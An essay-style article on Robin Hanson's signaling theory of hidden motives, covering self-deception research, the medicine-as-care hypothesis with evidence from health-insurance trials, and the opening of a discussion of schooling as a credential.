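# Hansonian explanation: signaling, hidden motives and "X is not about Y"

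## What "X is not about Y" means and the theory behind it

A Hansonian explanation attributes a common behavior to a motive that people rarely admit, most often the wish to gain status, show loyalty or display ability. The name comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped pioneer prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He has developed most of his ideas about human motives on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

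In 2008 Hanson posted a list of fourteen short denials on Overcoming Bias, in a post titled *Politics isn't about Policy* after the last of them. He also denied that medicine is about health, school about learning, clothes about comfort and church about God. He wrote that the list summed up much of his "contrarian world view", but in the post he argued only for the entry on politics.

Hanson uses "X is not about Y" to mean that people commonly say Y is the function that drives most X behavior, while some other function, Z, drives it more. Someone who says in this sense that church isn't about God can accept that many people attend in order to worship. The claim is only that something else, say the wish to belong to a group whose members look after each other, accounts for more of the churchgoing, so pointing to a sincere worshipper doesn't refute it.

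Hanson did not say in the post how to measure how much a function drives a behavior. The obvious way is to look for cases where Y and Z call for different behavior and see which behavior people choose. Hanson calls it a puzzle when people keep doing X in ways that serve Y badly, and these puzzles are the main evidence for everything that follows.

A full Hansonian explanation makes three claims: the stated purpose explains the behavior badly, a hidden purpose explains it better, and people evolved to be unaware of the hidden purpose. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others. In 2008 Hanson barely made the third claim. He wrote that many people know quite well what X is really about and think everyone is better off pretending. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Homo Hypocritus Signals*, he treated our "incredible ignorance" of our own purposes as what most needed explaining.

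### Signals, and why it might help not to notice them

Signaling means acting so that others infer something about you. If a man sits among strangers with his arms spread and his chest open, they can infer that he feels safe. They have reason to believe it, because someone who expected a blow would put himself in danger by sitting like that. Inverted Passion's *Notes from The Elephant in the Brain* gives open posture as an example of an honest signal. Such a signal can be easy for an honest person to send, as long as it is hard or dangerous to fake. A frightened man can say "I feel perfectly safe" as easily as a relaxed one, so others learn little from hearing it.

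The man in the chair probably doesn't know he is signaling. His ignorance is harmless and needs no special theory, since people are unaware of most of what their bodies do. Hanson needs the stronger claim that being unaware of a purpose can itself be useful.

He took the idea from Robert Trivers, the evolutionary biologist known for his theories of reciprocal altruism and parental investment, who died in March 2026 (*Robert L. Trivers, Evolutionary Biologist Who Transformed the Science of Social Behavior*, Skeptic, 2026). Trivers made the argument in one sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals gain by deceiving each other, natural selection favors animals that are good at spotting deceit. Selection then favors deceivers that don't give themselves away "by the subtle signs of self-knowledge", and the surest way to hide those signs is to be unaware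 of the deception.

von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, added two further benefits. A liar carries a mental load that a believer does not: he has to suppress the truth, build a consistent story, remember it and control his body while telling it, to use the inventory that Pelligra gives in *Trivers and the theory of self-deception*. And if the deception comes to light, people may punish an honest mistake less harshly than a lie.

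According to Eliason's reading notes on the book Hanson later co-wrote, hiding knowledge from yourself helps only when other people can partly see into your mind and reward or punish you for what they see, so it wouldn't help a hermit.

### Homo hypocritus

Trivers explains why a deceiver might gain from self-deception, but not why people had so much to hide. Hanson's answer, in the Overcoming Bias post *Homo Hypocritus*, starts from the size of the human brain.

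Big brains use a lot of energy, so a species should evolve them only where the benefit is large enough. Hanson argued that among primates the benefit comes from coalition politics. The top chimpanzee is often the one with the strongest coalition rather than the strongest body, and that coalition gets first claim on food and mates and the best protection from predators. Holding allies together, tracking everyone else's alliances and knowing when to switch sides all take brainpower. Hanson noted that humans have the biggest brains of any primate and that over the last two million years hominid brains grew most where populations were densest, which also suggests social pressure. He thought rival theories fit less well. Polygamous species tend to have smaller brains, which counts against the theory that brains grew through sexual selection. Copying a neighbor's tool takes less brainpower than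 inventing one, which counts against the theory that they grew through toolmaking.

Nomadic foragers are the best living guide to how our ancestors lived, but anthropologists who study them report very little open dominance. Bands share food, make decisions together and forbid violence. They punish a man who brags, rages or gives orders by avoiding him, exiling him or, if need be, killing him. In a band that enforced these norms consistently, a brilliant schemer would gain little, since he couldn't take the meat or the women and would get his fair share regardless. Language may have needed a large brain to get started, but Hanson reasoned that brains could have shrunk after that, and yet they stayed big.

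Hanson's answer is that norms are vague. A norm of sharing food, for example, can leave unclear how much food people must offer, of what quality, and how conveniently. Cleverness helps because people, not chance, decide the doubtful cases, and clever people can influence those decisions. Hanson described five ways to do this, which appear below with his labels in italics. Suppose a band expects its hunters to share meat, and one hunter wants more than his share for himself and his friends.

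- *Unnormed*: the norm covers meat, and nobody has a rule about tips. The hunter tells only his friends where the ripe fruit is, and now they owe him.
- *Skirt*: he hands out every portion that the norm requires, but the stringy ones go to people he doesn't need.
- *Cover*: a woman sees him eat the liver on the way home. Whether she reports it depends on whose side she is on, and he has taken care that she is on his.
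- *Frame*: someone complains anyway. He argues that a mouthful on the trail keeps a hunter on his feet and was never "meat" in the sense of the rule.
- *Conspire*: his friends agree among themselves to speak of him as a generous man having a bad season, and by nightfall most of the camp sees it that way.

Self-deception helps here because most norms come with a second norm against deliberately dodging them. A hunter who consciously plans all this commits an extra offense, while one who sincerely believes he is just doing his job, and bends the rules without noticing, does not. Hanson calls the resulting creature "man the sly rule bender". Applied to the 2008 list, the argument is that our ancestors punished open, conscious displays of ability and loyalty, so their descendants make such displays covertly and unconsciously.

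As evidence, Hanson pointed to a taste for rules that take judgment to apply. Foragers often forbid marriage with a far wider range of relatives than genetics requires, and many allow accusations of sorcery without concrete proof. Robin Dunbar, the best-known proponent of the theory that primate brains grew to handle social life, told Hanson that the hypothesis was close to his own view. That is encouraging, but all of this shows only that the hypothesis fits the evidence. Broad incest rules may have other uses, such as pushing families to marry outward and gain allies. Showing that people benefit from bending rules also doesn't show that they benefit enough to account for the human brain.

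In Overcoming Bias' *Why Pretend?*, Hanson listed nineteen questions that a complete account of "pretending to do X while really doing Y" would have to answer, and admitted that he had no such account. (Y in that post is the hidden activity, the reverse of the lettering in 2008.) Some are fairly easy to answer with the theory, such as why a rule-bender might be better off not knowing his own motives. It is much harder to explain why he should be ignorant of everyone else's, since a coalition player who misreads his rivals will lose to one who reads them correctly. Hanson asked why we are unaware that our associates are pretending, why experience doesn't teach us faster, and why we don't believe the people who tell us. His tentative, partial answers were that people who take the official story at face value make better associates "in junior roles", and that anyone who exposes another's pretense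 may face retaliation from a hidden coalition.

### The Elephant in the Brain

The fullest statement of the theory is *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which Hanson wrote with Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer. The title adapts "the elephant in the room". Their elephant is a fact about our own minds that we prefer not to look at: we scheme for our own advantage and benefit from pretending otherwise. Simler and Hanson argue that institutions also serve covert agendas alongside their official ones, partly by design.

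The first part of *The Elephant in the Brain* presents the general theory, with chapters on animal behavior, signaling, social norms and self-deception. The second part covers ten areas of life: art, body language, charity, consumption, conversation, education, laughter, medicine, politics and religion. For each one, the book gives the purpose that people usually state in public, lists several puzzles that this purpose explains poorly, and proposes another main purpose that explains them better.

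Simler and Hanson propose that laughter signals to others that "this is only play", although people tend to think of it as a response to jokes. Their proposal explains well why a great deal of laughter follows remarks that nobody would call jokes, and why speakers laugh more than their listeners, which would be odd if laughter were a reaction to being amused. It explains less well why people laugh alone. Artir Kel, who reviewed the book on his blog Nintil, recalled chuckling over a massacre in a novel when the scattered clues finally made sense. Since he had no one to reassure, he suspected that laughter has more than one function.

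*The Elephant in the Brain* aims to show that hidden motives are common and important, more than a small correction to the view that people act for the reasons they give. Simler and Hanson expected most readers to accept about 70 percent of the book.

How to judge a Hansonian explanation depends a good deal on the kind of cause it describes. Replying to Kel in Overcoming Bias' *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson wrote that the book deals in "distal, not proximate, causes". A distal cause is why a behavior evolved or persists, while a proximate cause is what moves a person to act in the moment. Kel gives the example of a couple having sex with contraception. Reproduction explains why sex is pleasurable, but the couple are having it for the pleasure, and nobody would accuse them of hypocrisy for saying so. On this reading, "medicine isn't about health" is a claim about why people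 keep buying so much medicine, not directly about what a patient has in mind in the waiting room.

That is a reasonable kind of claim, but "motive" and "self-deception" ordinarily refer to what goes on inside a person. If the book's explanations are purely distal, it could drop both words and lose little. Otherwise, someone has to study the psychological processes those words describe.

### Testing the self-deception step

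No one tested Trivers's idea directly for about four decades. In the cleanest experiment so far, reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), the economists Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and sorted them into anonymous groups of four. They then told half of the participants, but not the others, that they could earn €15 by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two of their group. The experimenters paid for accurate estimates, so participants could expect to earn less if they exaggerated.

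Two of every four people finish in the top two, so well-calibrated estimates would average 50 percent. The uninformed half averaged 57.8 percent, while the half who expected to do some persuading averaged 62.0 percent.

The gap is small and barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). It misses that threshold if one leaves out a single participant in the uninformed half, who put their chances at 5 percent. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore repeated the comparison with 400 new people and found a larger gap, 60.8 percent against 54.4, with much stronger statistical support.

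They also tested whether the extra confidence made people more persuasive. Before the interviews, each would-be persuader saw a colored ball that indicated, with 75% accuracy, whether he or she had made the top two. Luck therefore made some people more confident and others less. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of that person by about a third of a point, even though the interview consisted of one sentence and a few seconds of being looked at. In some sessions the interviewers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, and in those sessions confidence seemed to have no effect. But the random feedback had gone wrong in those sessions, so the result is hard to interpret.

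Other teams have found much the same. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, paid some participants to judge their own test performance accurately and others to convince a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade overestimated themselves more and, when given the chance, sought information about their performance in ways likely to turn up good news. The working-paper version adds that the inflated confidence made people more persuasive. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, Trivers's own team had asked 306 people online to watch videos of a fictional man called Mark and write a persuasive speech about him, with a bonus for effective speeches. When the flattering videos came first, writers assigned to make Mark likable privately rated him around 80 out of 100, compared with around 50 among those assigned to make him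 dislikable.

So expecting to have to persuade someone does shift what people privately believe, and the shift can help them persuade. This supports Trivers. It is weaker support for Hanson, because the participants in these experiments knew they would be paid for persuading. Their opinions of their own test scores, or of Mark, changed, but they were not unaware of their motive. The theory behind the 2008 list requires people to be unaware, throughout their lives, of why they go to school or see a doctor.

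More recent work hasn't closed that gap. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025), people who had the answers to one test predicted higher scores for themselves on the next, but did no better than anyone else. Negative feedback lowered their predictions. The participants had no audience to fool, so the result shows flattering belief without the social purpose Trivers proposed for it.

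*The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues, 2026) looked for more direct evidence of self-deception. In the study, 32 Italian students solved puzzles and then insisted to a supposed expert in lie detection that they had performed among the best, while electrodes measured the sweat response of their skin. Before each encounter, a computer told them at random that they were certainly among the best, probably among the best, probably among the worst or certainly among the worst. The skin response was strongest when students had been told they were certainly among the worst, weakest when they had been told they were certainly among the best, and in between when the feedback was uncertain. Romano Cappi and colleagues suggest that the students given uncertain feedback may have been partly deceiving themselves, while their bodies still responded to the lie.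 But students who were simply unsure how they had done should also show an intermediate response. The team did not preregister the study, and they call it a preliminary step.

### Whether bias counts as self-deception

Kel's central objection is that evidence of biased thinking does not show that the mind keeps the truth and hides it. He agrees with much of what Simler and Hanson say about the world, including that education is largely signaling. But he denies that they have shown self-deception, which he defines as believing one thing while acting as if, at some hidden level, you know the opposite.

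One of the book's examples shows the difference. Croyle, Loftus and colleagues (2006) asked people months after a cholesterol test what their result had been. By Kel's account, about 45 percent remembered a healthier number and 24 percent a less healthy one, so memory leaned in the flattering direction. But nobody checked whether the people who misremembered still had the true figure stored in memory, and nearly 89 percent correctly recalled whether their risk was low, medium or high, which is what matters for acting on the result. The experiment about Mark supports the same point. Participants also had to guess the average rating that other people would give him, and those guesses had shifted along with their own opinions. If they still had an unbiased estimate of Mark, they failed to use it when it would have been useful.

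The psychologist Steven Pinker, who admired Trivers's theory, had argued for the same distinction years earlier. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), he wrote that the term "self-deception" is warranted only when a mind holds two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one not, and the part with the accurate one controls what information reaches the other. An inaccurate thermostat isn't deceiving itself, because it has no accurate representation to hide.

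Trivers used the term more loosely. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* he defined it as the active misrepresentation of reality to the conscious mind, and he and von Hippel later applied it to almost any bias that favors welcome information in a way that reflects the person's goals. Because so many commentators objected, von Hippel and Trivers's reply, *Reflections on self-deception*, opens with the question of whether two representations are necessary. The psychologist Robert Kurzban would drop the term altogether. In *Two problems with "self-deception"*, Kurzban (2011) accepts that being wrong can be a social advantage, but doubts that there is a single self that could deceive or be deceived. His essay *Hypocrisy* describes the brain as a set of specialized systems, some of them working at cross-purposes, so that a person's words and deeds will eventually conflict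 even if nobody is hiding anything from anybody.

Hanson's reply to Kel was mostly about how they used terms. He and Simler had noticed that people seem "suspiciously unaware" of familiar purposes that have a simple connection to their behavior. They call "such a lack of awareness, created on purpose" self-deception, and Trivers's usage is compatible with theirs. They had not tried to settle how much people lie and how much they are unconscious of their motives, which Hanson said varies greatly by culture, person and context. He granted that the book's claims may be wrong under Kel's reading of the terms, and that he and Simler had not proven the hidden motives to be central. Their priority was to make the alternative purposes plausible to a wide audience.

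The reply works for most of the book, since a purpose can keep a behavior going whether or not anyone's brain has a record of it. It doesn't cover Simler and Hanson's claim, in a passage that Kel quotes, that typically "at least part of our brain continues to know the truth", which they use to explain how self-deceivers avoid ruinous decisions. That is a proximate claim about two representations in one head, and the experiments have yet to support it.

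## Medicine as a way of showing care

Hanson argues that people give and accept medical care partly to show that they are allies and to be reassured of it. He has worked out this theory more fully than most of the other "X is not about Y" claims on his list. He wrote *Showing that you care* (2008) about ten years before the journal *Medical Hypotheses* published it, and set out much of the argument in an essay on bioethics, *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002).

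In Hanson's argument, our ancestors found it hard to know who would stand by them. A false friend can groom you or gossip with you every day and still desert you, because each occasion takes little effort. He is less likely to feed you through a long illness, so rare, demanding help is better evidence of long-term loyalty. Hanson pointed to the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, who fall sick or get hurt about once a month. Relatives and friends bring them food, and those who have given more tend to get more when they are sick themselves. Fighting alongside someone in a war or a revenge killing would be just as good a sign of loyalty, but the state has taken over most of that fighting, which leaves caring for the sick as one of the few strong ancient signals still available.

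Hanson compares medical care to a box of chocolates. The giver hopes the chocolates taste good, but he chooses a box big enough to set him apart from people who care less, rather than guessing how hungry the other person is. He gets no credit for quality that only he knows about, so he has little reason to find out how good the chocolates are. He may still care sincerely about the other person.

By the same logic, patients and their families should neglect information about quality that their friends don't have, and respond to news that everyone has heard. Pennsylvania once published risk-adjusted death rates after heart surgery for individual surgeons and hospitals. Patients could choose among local hospitals with rates from 1 to 5 percent. Only 4 of 474 patients said the figures had influenced their choice, and 8 percent said they would pay $50 to see them. In another study, a hospital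 with twice the death rate of its rival lost 0.8 percent of its patients, while a hospital lost 9 percent after a press report of one suspicious death. This fits the theory, but vivid stories also tend to sway people more than tables of rates even when loyalty isn't at issue.

Hanson used the same few assumptions to explain several other puzzles:

- Many charities help people through illness, and few help them through divorce or unemployment. On Hanson's account, our ancestors judged loyalty especially by who helped in a health crisis.
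- Women, married people and parents see doctors more often than others, although they tend to be healthier. Hanson suggests that they need more reassurance of loyalty.
- Within a country, the rich spend a smaller share of their income on medicine than the poor do, yet rich countries spend a larger share than poor ones. Hanson assumes that allies were most valuable in hard times, so people evolved to invest in them when times were good. A society that grows richer then spends proportionally more on care.
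- Voters support national health insurance but not international health insurance. Hanson thinks that they are showing loyalty to their nation, and that leaders use the insurance to win loyalty. Germany introduced it in 1883 partly to gain the allegiance of discontented workers.
- People want to regulate the health habits of others, especially the poor. You care about a friend on the condition that he remains your friend, while he cares about himself regardless. You therefore want him to plan for a future in which he has plenty of allies, and that means looking after his health more than he would choose to.
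- Placebos make patients feel better. Hanson, in *Placebos Show Care*, doubted that our ancestors' remedies worked well enough for the body to have learned to trust a pill. He thinks that what calms the patient is the evidence of someone's concern.

In the 2002 essay, Hanson acknowledged the worry that an evolutionary story can explain anything, and he tried to guard against this by explaining many puzzles with few assumptions. He does this quite well, but most of the puzzles also have ordinary explanations. In a blog post also titled *Showing That You Care*, he quoted referees who had turned the paper down. One objected that taxpayers don't place much weight on the care of a single anonymous stranger. Another thought that practical obstacles were enough to explain why there is no international health insurance.

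The model also works whether or not people know that they buy medical care to show concern. People say, apparently sincerely, that they buy it to improve health, and they keep buying it after Hanson shows them evidence that the extra care does little. He concluded from this that they don't know their motive.

### What extra medicine does for health

The puzzle Hanson found most striking is that marginal medicine, the extra care people receive when it is cheaper or more plentiful, seems to have almost no effect on health. If he is right, people buy more medicine than the health benefits justify. It doesn't follow that they buy it to show that they care, because patients who pay little at the point of use and can't tell good treatments from bad would also buy too much. The motive could also be real even if the extra medicine worked, just as chocolates bought to impress someone can taste good.

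The best support for Hanson's claim about health comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment. In the 1970s the research organization RAND randomly assigned people to insurance plans, ranging from free care to plans that paid for very little until a family had spent a large sum. Hanson writes in *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness* that about 7,700 people took part for three to five years. Those with free care used about a third more care, measured in dollars. They ended up with more eyeglasses, more filled teeth and more days on which sickness or the medical system kept them from doing what they wanted. Otherwise their health was not significantly different. The estimated gain in life expectancy was about seven weeks, too small to distinguish from zero, while Hanson put the gain from not smoking at three years.

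Since most Americans pay little directly for their care, Hanson treated the free plan as representative of their situation. An increase of a third makes up a quarter of the new total, so he thought that RAND had tested roughly the last quarter of American medical spending. In "Cut Medicine in Half", the lead essay in a debate that Cato Unbound summarized in *Half Right* (2007), he proposed cutting spending by half. He went beyond what RAND had tested because the United States spent so much more than other countries without obvious gains in health. In response, the Harvard economist David Cutler agreed that a lot of medical spending adds little value.

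In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that the trials lacked statistical power, meaning they were unlikely to detect a benefit even if there was one. Insurance can improve health only if people see a doctor more, the extra visits produce diagnoses, the diagnoses lead to treatment, and the treatment works. The effect shrinks at each step because some patients drop out.

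In the RAND experiment, blood pressure improved on the free plan (p = 0.03). Hanson dismissed the result because chance would produce about one success among roughly thirty measures. But Alexander cited a follow-up analysis which found that people with high blood pressure were 20 percentage points more likely to get treatment if their care was free. The improvement was three times as large among them as among everyone else, and chance is unlikely to concentrate a gain among the patients doctors were treating. RAND's researchers estimated that free care would prevent about 11 deaths over five years among 1,000 fifty-year-old men at elevated risk. The experiment could therefore detect a benefit of this kind, but it was unlikely to find one for smoking or weight because doctors in the 1970s had no good drugs for either.

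The Oregon trial shows the statistical power problem most clearly. In 2008 the state had more applicants for Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor Americans, than it could afford to cover, so it held a lottery. About 8,700 people gained coverage, and Alexander estimates that they used about a third more care than those who lost the lottery. After two years the insured group had less medical debt and less depression, and rated their own health higher, although about two-thirds of the improvement in self-rated health came before they had time to use the insurance. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar did not differ significantly between the groups.

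Alexander checked whether the Oregon study could have detected the expected effect on blood sugar. Doctors track diabetes with a measure called HbA1c, which is normally around 5 percent and which diabetes drugs lower by about one percentage point. Insurance increased the share of people taking the drugs by about 5 percentage points. If the drugs worked as well as they had in earlier trials, the insured group's average HbA1c should have fallen by 5 percent of one point, or 0.05 percentage points. The margin of error was 0.1 percentage points in either direction, so the researchers could have detected an effect only if it was about twice as large as expected. Their null result for diabetes is therefore no evidence against the drugs.

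The results from Karnataka, in southern India, are harder to interpret. Researchers there randomly offered free or cheap hospital insurance to some of the roughly 52,000 people in their study. Eighteen months later, 13.46 percent of the group with free insurance were using it each year, against 7.72 percent of the control group. After three and a half years, the figures had fallen to 2.56 and 0.64 percent. The researchers found no measurable improvement in health and could rule out average effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Hanson wrote in *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine* that he couldn't see how anyone could call such a study underpowered.

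But people can use an insurance card without getting more treatment. The trial found no significant increase in surgery or hospital births. Many people didn't know how to use the card, and more than half of those who tried said the doctor had refused it. The increase in use was statistically significant only when the researchers included the effect of neighbors' insurance along with that of a household's own. The trial puts an upper limit on what handing out hospital insurance achieved in Karnataka, but it is much weaker evidence about what an additional operation would have achieved.

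The fourth trial was large enough to measure effects on mortality. The US Internal Revenue Service wanted to send letters to about 4.5 million households that had paid a tax penalty for lacking health insurance, but it had money for only 3.9 million, so it chose the recipients at random. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, in *Health Insurance and Mortality*, followed both groups for two years. The letters added only 0.23 months of coverage on average, but previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64 in households that got one were 0.06 percentage points less likely to die, or one fewer death for every 1,648 people (p = 0.01). The trial tracked months of coverage, so how much extra care people received is unknown.

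Goldin and colleagues estimated the effect of insurance itself by attributing the whole difference in deaths to the small amount of additional coverage, which gave a 10.1 percent cut in mortality for each insured month. Hanson thought the figure absurd. If each month leaves 89.9 percent of the previous risk, then after 24 months fully insured people would die at about one-thirteenth (0.899^24) the rate of the uninsured, a gap he thought people would already have noticed. He also complained that the result depended on the choice of ages, since the p-values for five other age ranges ran from 0.044 to 0.319.

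Goldin replied in an email that Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. He wrote that nobody should expect the first few months of insurance to have the same effect as later ones, so Hanson couldn't project the monthly figure forward. That seems right. A newly insured man might get a long-postponed heart drug in the first month and only renew the prescription after that. Including younger adults makes the effect harder to detect, because they seldom die and the letter was less likely to prompt them to buy insurance. Goldin added that the two groups had the same death rate before the letters went out and different rates afterwards, a pattern that noise doesn't usually produce.

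He conceded that the trial gives strong evidence that insurance saves lives but weak evidence about how many. The plausible range started at 2.2 percent a month, and Goldin thought the lower part of the range most likely. Even compounded in Hanson's way, 2.2 percent comes to 41 percent over two years, which is large but no longer absurd.

### Which half to cut

Alexander had opened the exchange by saying that Hanson more or less believes medicine doesn't work. As part of his evidence that it does, he cited the fall in deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, from 20 percent in 1995 to 12.4 percent in 2015, even though the later patients were older. Hanson replied that he had never meant that all medicine is useless. He quoted *The Elephant in the Brain*, which praises vaccines and emergency care and asks only whether, say, $7,000 of medicine a year makes people healthier than $5,000 does.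 He said that if he had thought medicine useless at every level of spending, he would have proposed cutting all of it.

But treatments aren't labeled as marginal, as Alexander pointed out in *Response to Hanson On Health Care*. He offered Hanson three positions. The first is that nobody can tell good treatments from bad, but the average treatment is worth having, so there is no reason to cut. The second is that nobody can tell and the average treatment isn't worth its cost, so people should doubt antibiotics and cancer drugs as much as any other treatment. The third is that people can tell, and should keep the good treatments and drop the bad ones, which is what most doctors already believe. As a concrete example, Alexander asked whether he should buy the $300 helmet that specialists had recommended for his baby's misshapen head.

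Hanson chose the last position, although he thought doctors would not identify nearly enough waste to cut medicine in half. He explained that each study of marginal medicine has its own way of identifying it, and that patients can use the same methods. They can ask whether doctors in low-spending regions or small hospitals provide a treatment, how Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, rates it, and how strongly their own doctor recommends it. They can also ask whether they would pay for it themselves if their insurance didn't.

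Alexander wrote that he basically agreed, apologized for his suspicion, and called Hanson's position "not too far away from mine", though he still disagreed about the insurance studies. His suspicion had been understandable. Hanson had earlier written that doctors don't seem to see a difference between common and marginal care, and if that is true, asking how strongly a doctor recommends something won't help much. He had also compared economists who wanted to find the useful parts of medicine before cutting anything to a monkey trapped because it won't let go of a nut inside a gourd.

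Goldin raised a more serious problem with the advice to ask what you would pay for yourself, citing a paper called *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*. Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, gives 65-year-olds a drug budget that depends on their month of birth, and their own costs jump once they exceed it. When the budget was $100 a month smaller, monthly deaths rose by 13.9 percent. The patients at highest risk of a heart attack cut back more than others on the drugs that would have helped them most. Alexander acknowledged that stopping a drug can be more dangerous than never starting it, so the result may overstate the harm of high prices in general. But Hanson's argument requires that patients who face a price give up useful and useless medicine in roughly equal amounts, or give up more of the useless, and these patients disproportionately gave up useful medicine.

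### Newly insured people and well-insured people

The largest study of insurance and death came after the exchange. In *Saved by Medicaid* (2025), Wyse and Meyer linked census and tax records for 37 million low-income American adults and compared states that expanded Medicaid at different times or not at all. In states that expanded it, enrollment rose by 12 percentage points and, according to UChicago News, mortality among all low-income adults fell by 2.5 percent. The expansions saved about 27,400 lives between 2010 and 2022.

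The 2.5 percent fall in mortality is an average over a group in which most people's coverage didn't change. If the expansions saved lives only by enrolling people, the whole reduction came from the 12 in every 100 who were newly covered. Their mortality would then have fallen by about 21 percent (2.5 percent divided by 0.12), assuming they would otherwise have died at about the same rate as the rest of the group.

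States were not randomly assigned to expand Medicaid, and Hanson distrusts studies of this kind because researchers can try many analyses and publish the one that finds an effect. Wyse and Meyer had much less room to do this because they registered their analysis plan in advance. Their result also agrees in direction with an earlier study by Miller, Johnson and Wherry, *Medicaid and Mortality*, which found a 9.4 percent fall in annual deaths among the adults most likely to benefit from the expansions.

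These findings bear only partly on Hanson's claim about excess medicine. A poor adult who gains Medicaid may be getting blood pressure pills for the first time, while someone with good insurance who spends $7,000 instead of $5,000 may be getting a second scan. Medicaid could therefore save many lives even if the extra spending by well-insured people saved none. But Hanson can't set the Medicaid studies aside for that reason and still rely on the Oregon study, where a lottery also gave Medicaid to poor adults. If the Oregon study tests his claim, so does Wyse and Meyer's, which covered far more people. The RAND experiment is closer to the comparison he wants, and even there the free plan seems to have helped people with high blood pressure.

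Hanson's milder claim, that much of the care well-insured people buy does little for their health, remains plausible. Alexander himself thinks that lots of medicine is useless, such as unnecessary tests and antibiotics for viral infections. But some care that looks wasteful in an insurance trial has benefits that nobody measured, such as one less day of severe pain from an ear infection.

### Testing the motive

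None of the insurance trials can show whether people buy marginal medicine to signal that they care. The experimenters varied the price of care or people's access to insurance, but not who was watching or what the patient would conclude about the person who helped. Free care is also slightly awkward for the theory. A husband who takes his wife to a free clinic gives up some time but no money, so the visit should be weaker evidence of his devotion than one he had to pay for. Hanson could answer that our ancient instincts don't depend on who pays, or that patients credit the employer or government that does, but the trials didn't test either idea.

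In another theory of medicine as a signal, the patient sends the signal. De Barra, Cownden and Jansson proposed it in *Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support* to explain why useless, painful and even harmful treatments are so common across cultures and throughout history. Sick people depend on others to look after them, which gives healthy people a reason to feign illness. Someone who only wants rest and free meals will probably refuse a purge or a bleeding, but someone who is really ill needs the help more and may accept. Submitting to an unpleasant treatment can therefore convince others that the illness is genuine, even if the treatment does nothing for it.

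De Barra and colleagues modeled this using evolutionary game theory. In their model, useless treatments can persist because of their effect on other people, which is part of what Hanson's explanation requires. But a model can show only that this could happen, not that patients and their helpers behave this way.

In Hanson's theory the helper signals loyalty and the patient infers it, so the two theories make different predictions. An expensive, comfortable treatment would signal loyalty well because the helper spends a lot on it, but it would be poor evidence of need because a malingerer would happily accept it. To test Hanson's version, an experimenter would have to vary what the helper gives up, keep the medical benefit the same, and see whether patients trust the helper more when the helper gives up more. Researchers would then still have to show that people buy more care of doubtful value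 when the patient or other allies will know who provided it.

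## Schooling as a credential and politics as a show of loyalty

Economists had a theory of schooling as a signal long before Hanson wrote that school isn't about learning. They have spent decades trying to measure how much of a graduate's extra pay comes from signaling, so there is more direct evidence about signaling in schooling than in medicine.

Simler and Hanson start from some odd facts about students and employers, which Kel lists in his Nintil review. Anyone can sit in on lectures at Stanford for free, but hardly anyone gets an education that way, since it doesn't lead to a degree. Students are happy when a teacher cancels class. They forget most of what they learn, and much of it, such as art and history, would be of little use at work even if they remembered it. Graduates earn more than non-graduates even in jobs like waiting tables. Employers also pay far more for the final year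 of college than for the earlier ones, although students presumably don't do most of their learning then.

Simler and Hanson think these facts make more sense if school mainly shows employers what kind of worker a student already was. An intelligence test would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't show whether someone will work hard for years at subjects other people chose.

### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence modeled schooling as a credential in 1973. Suppose that half of all workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2, and that employers can't tell them apart when hiring. Suppose also that schooling teaches nothing but is harder for the less productive workers. Each unit takes time and effort worth 1 to them and 0.5 to the more productive workers. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

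A less productive worker who studied would spend 1.5 to earn 2, netting 0.5, so he is better off skipping school and earning 1. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and nets 1.25, so she studies. Employers then find that workers with the schooling produce 2 and those without it produce 1, so they have no reason to change wages.

If nobody studied, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and both groups would be better off. But a productive worker can't get 1.5 by quitting school on her own, because employers would assume she was less productive and pay her 1. Lowering the requirement wouldn't help much. If employers asked for less than 1 unit, the less productive workers would study too. At exactly 1 unit, the more productive workers end up with 1.5, the same as if nobody studied.

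Real signaling may be less wasteful than in the example, where workers produce the same amount wherever they work. Huntington-Klein (2018) points out in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable* that employers who know what people are good at can put them in the right jobs, which raises output even if school taught them nothing.

### How much of the pay is for the signal

The main rival to signaling is human capital theory, which holds that graduates earn more because school made them more productive. The best-known case against it is *The Case Against Education* (2018) by Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason. Caplan relies heavily on the sheepskin effect, the extra pay that people with a degree get over people who spent as many years in school but didn't finish. *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?* (Kejriwal, Li and Totty, 2025) reports that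 he found estimates across studies of 3 to 27 percent for a high school diploma and 24 to 58 percent for a college one. Caplan inferred from the diploma evidence that signaling accounts for about 40 percent of the return to high school and 60 percent of the return to college. Given all the evidence, he settled on 80 percent for education as a whole.

Most labor economists think that estimate is far too high, as Caplan acknowledged on Econlib (2013). One reason is that after a few years employers can see how good a worker is and no longer need the diploma to judge. If graduates were being paid for a signal, their wage advantage should then fade, but studies typically find that it lasts or grows. In 2007 the economist Fabian Lange used this pattern to argue that signaling makes up at most 45 percent of the return to schooling, under the assumptions most favorable to signaling, and he preferred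 a ceiling of 10 percent.

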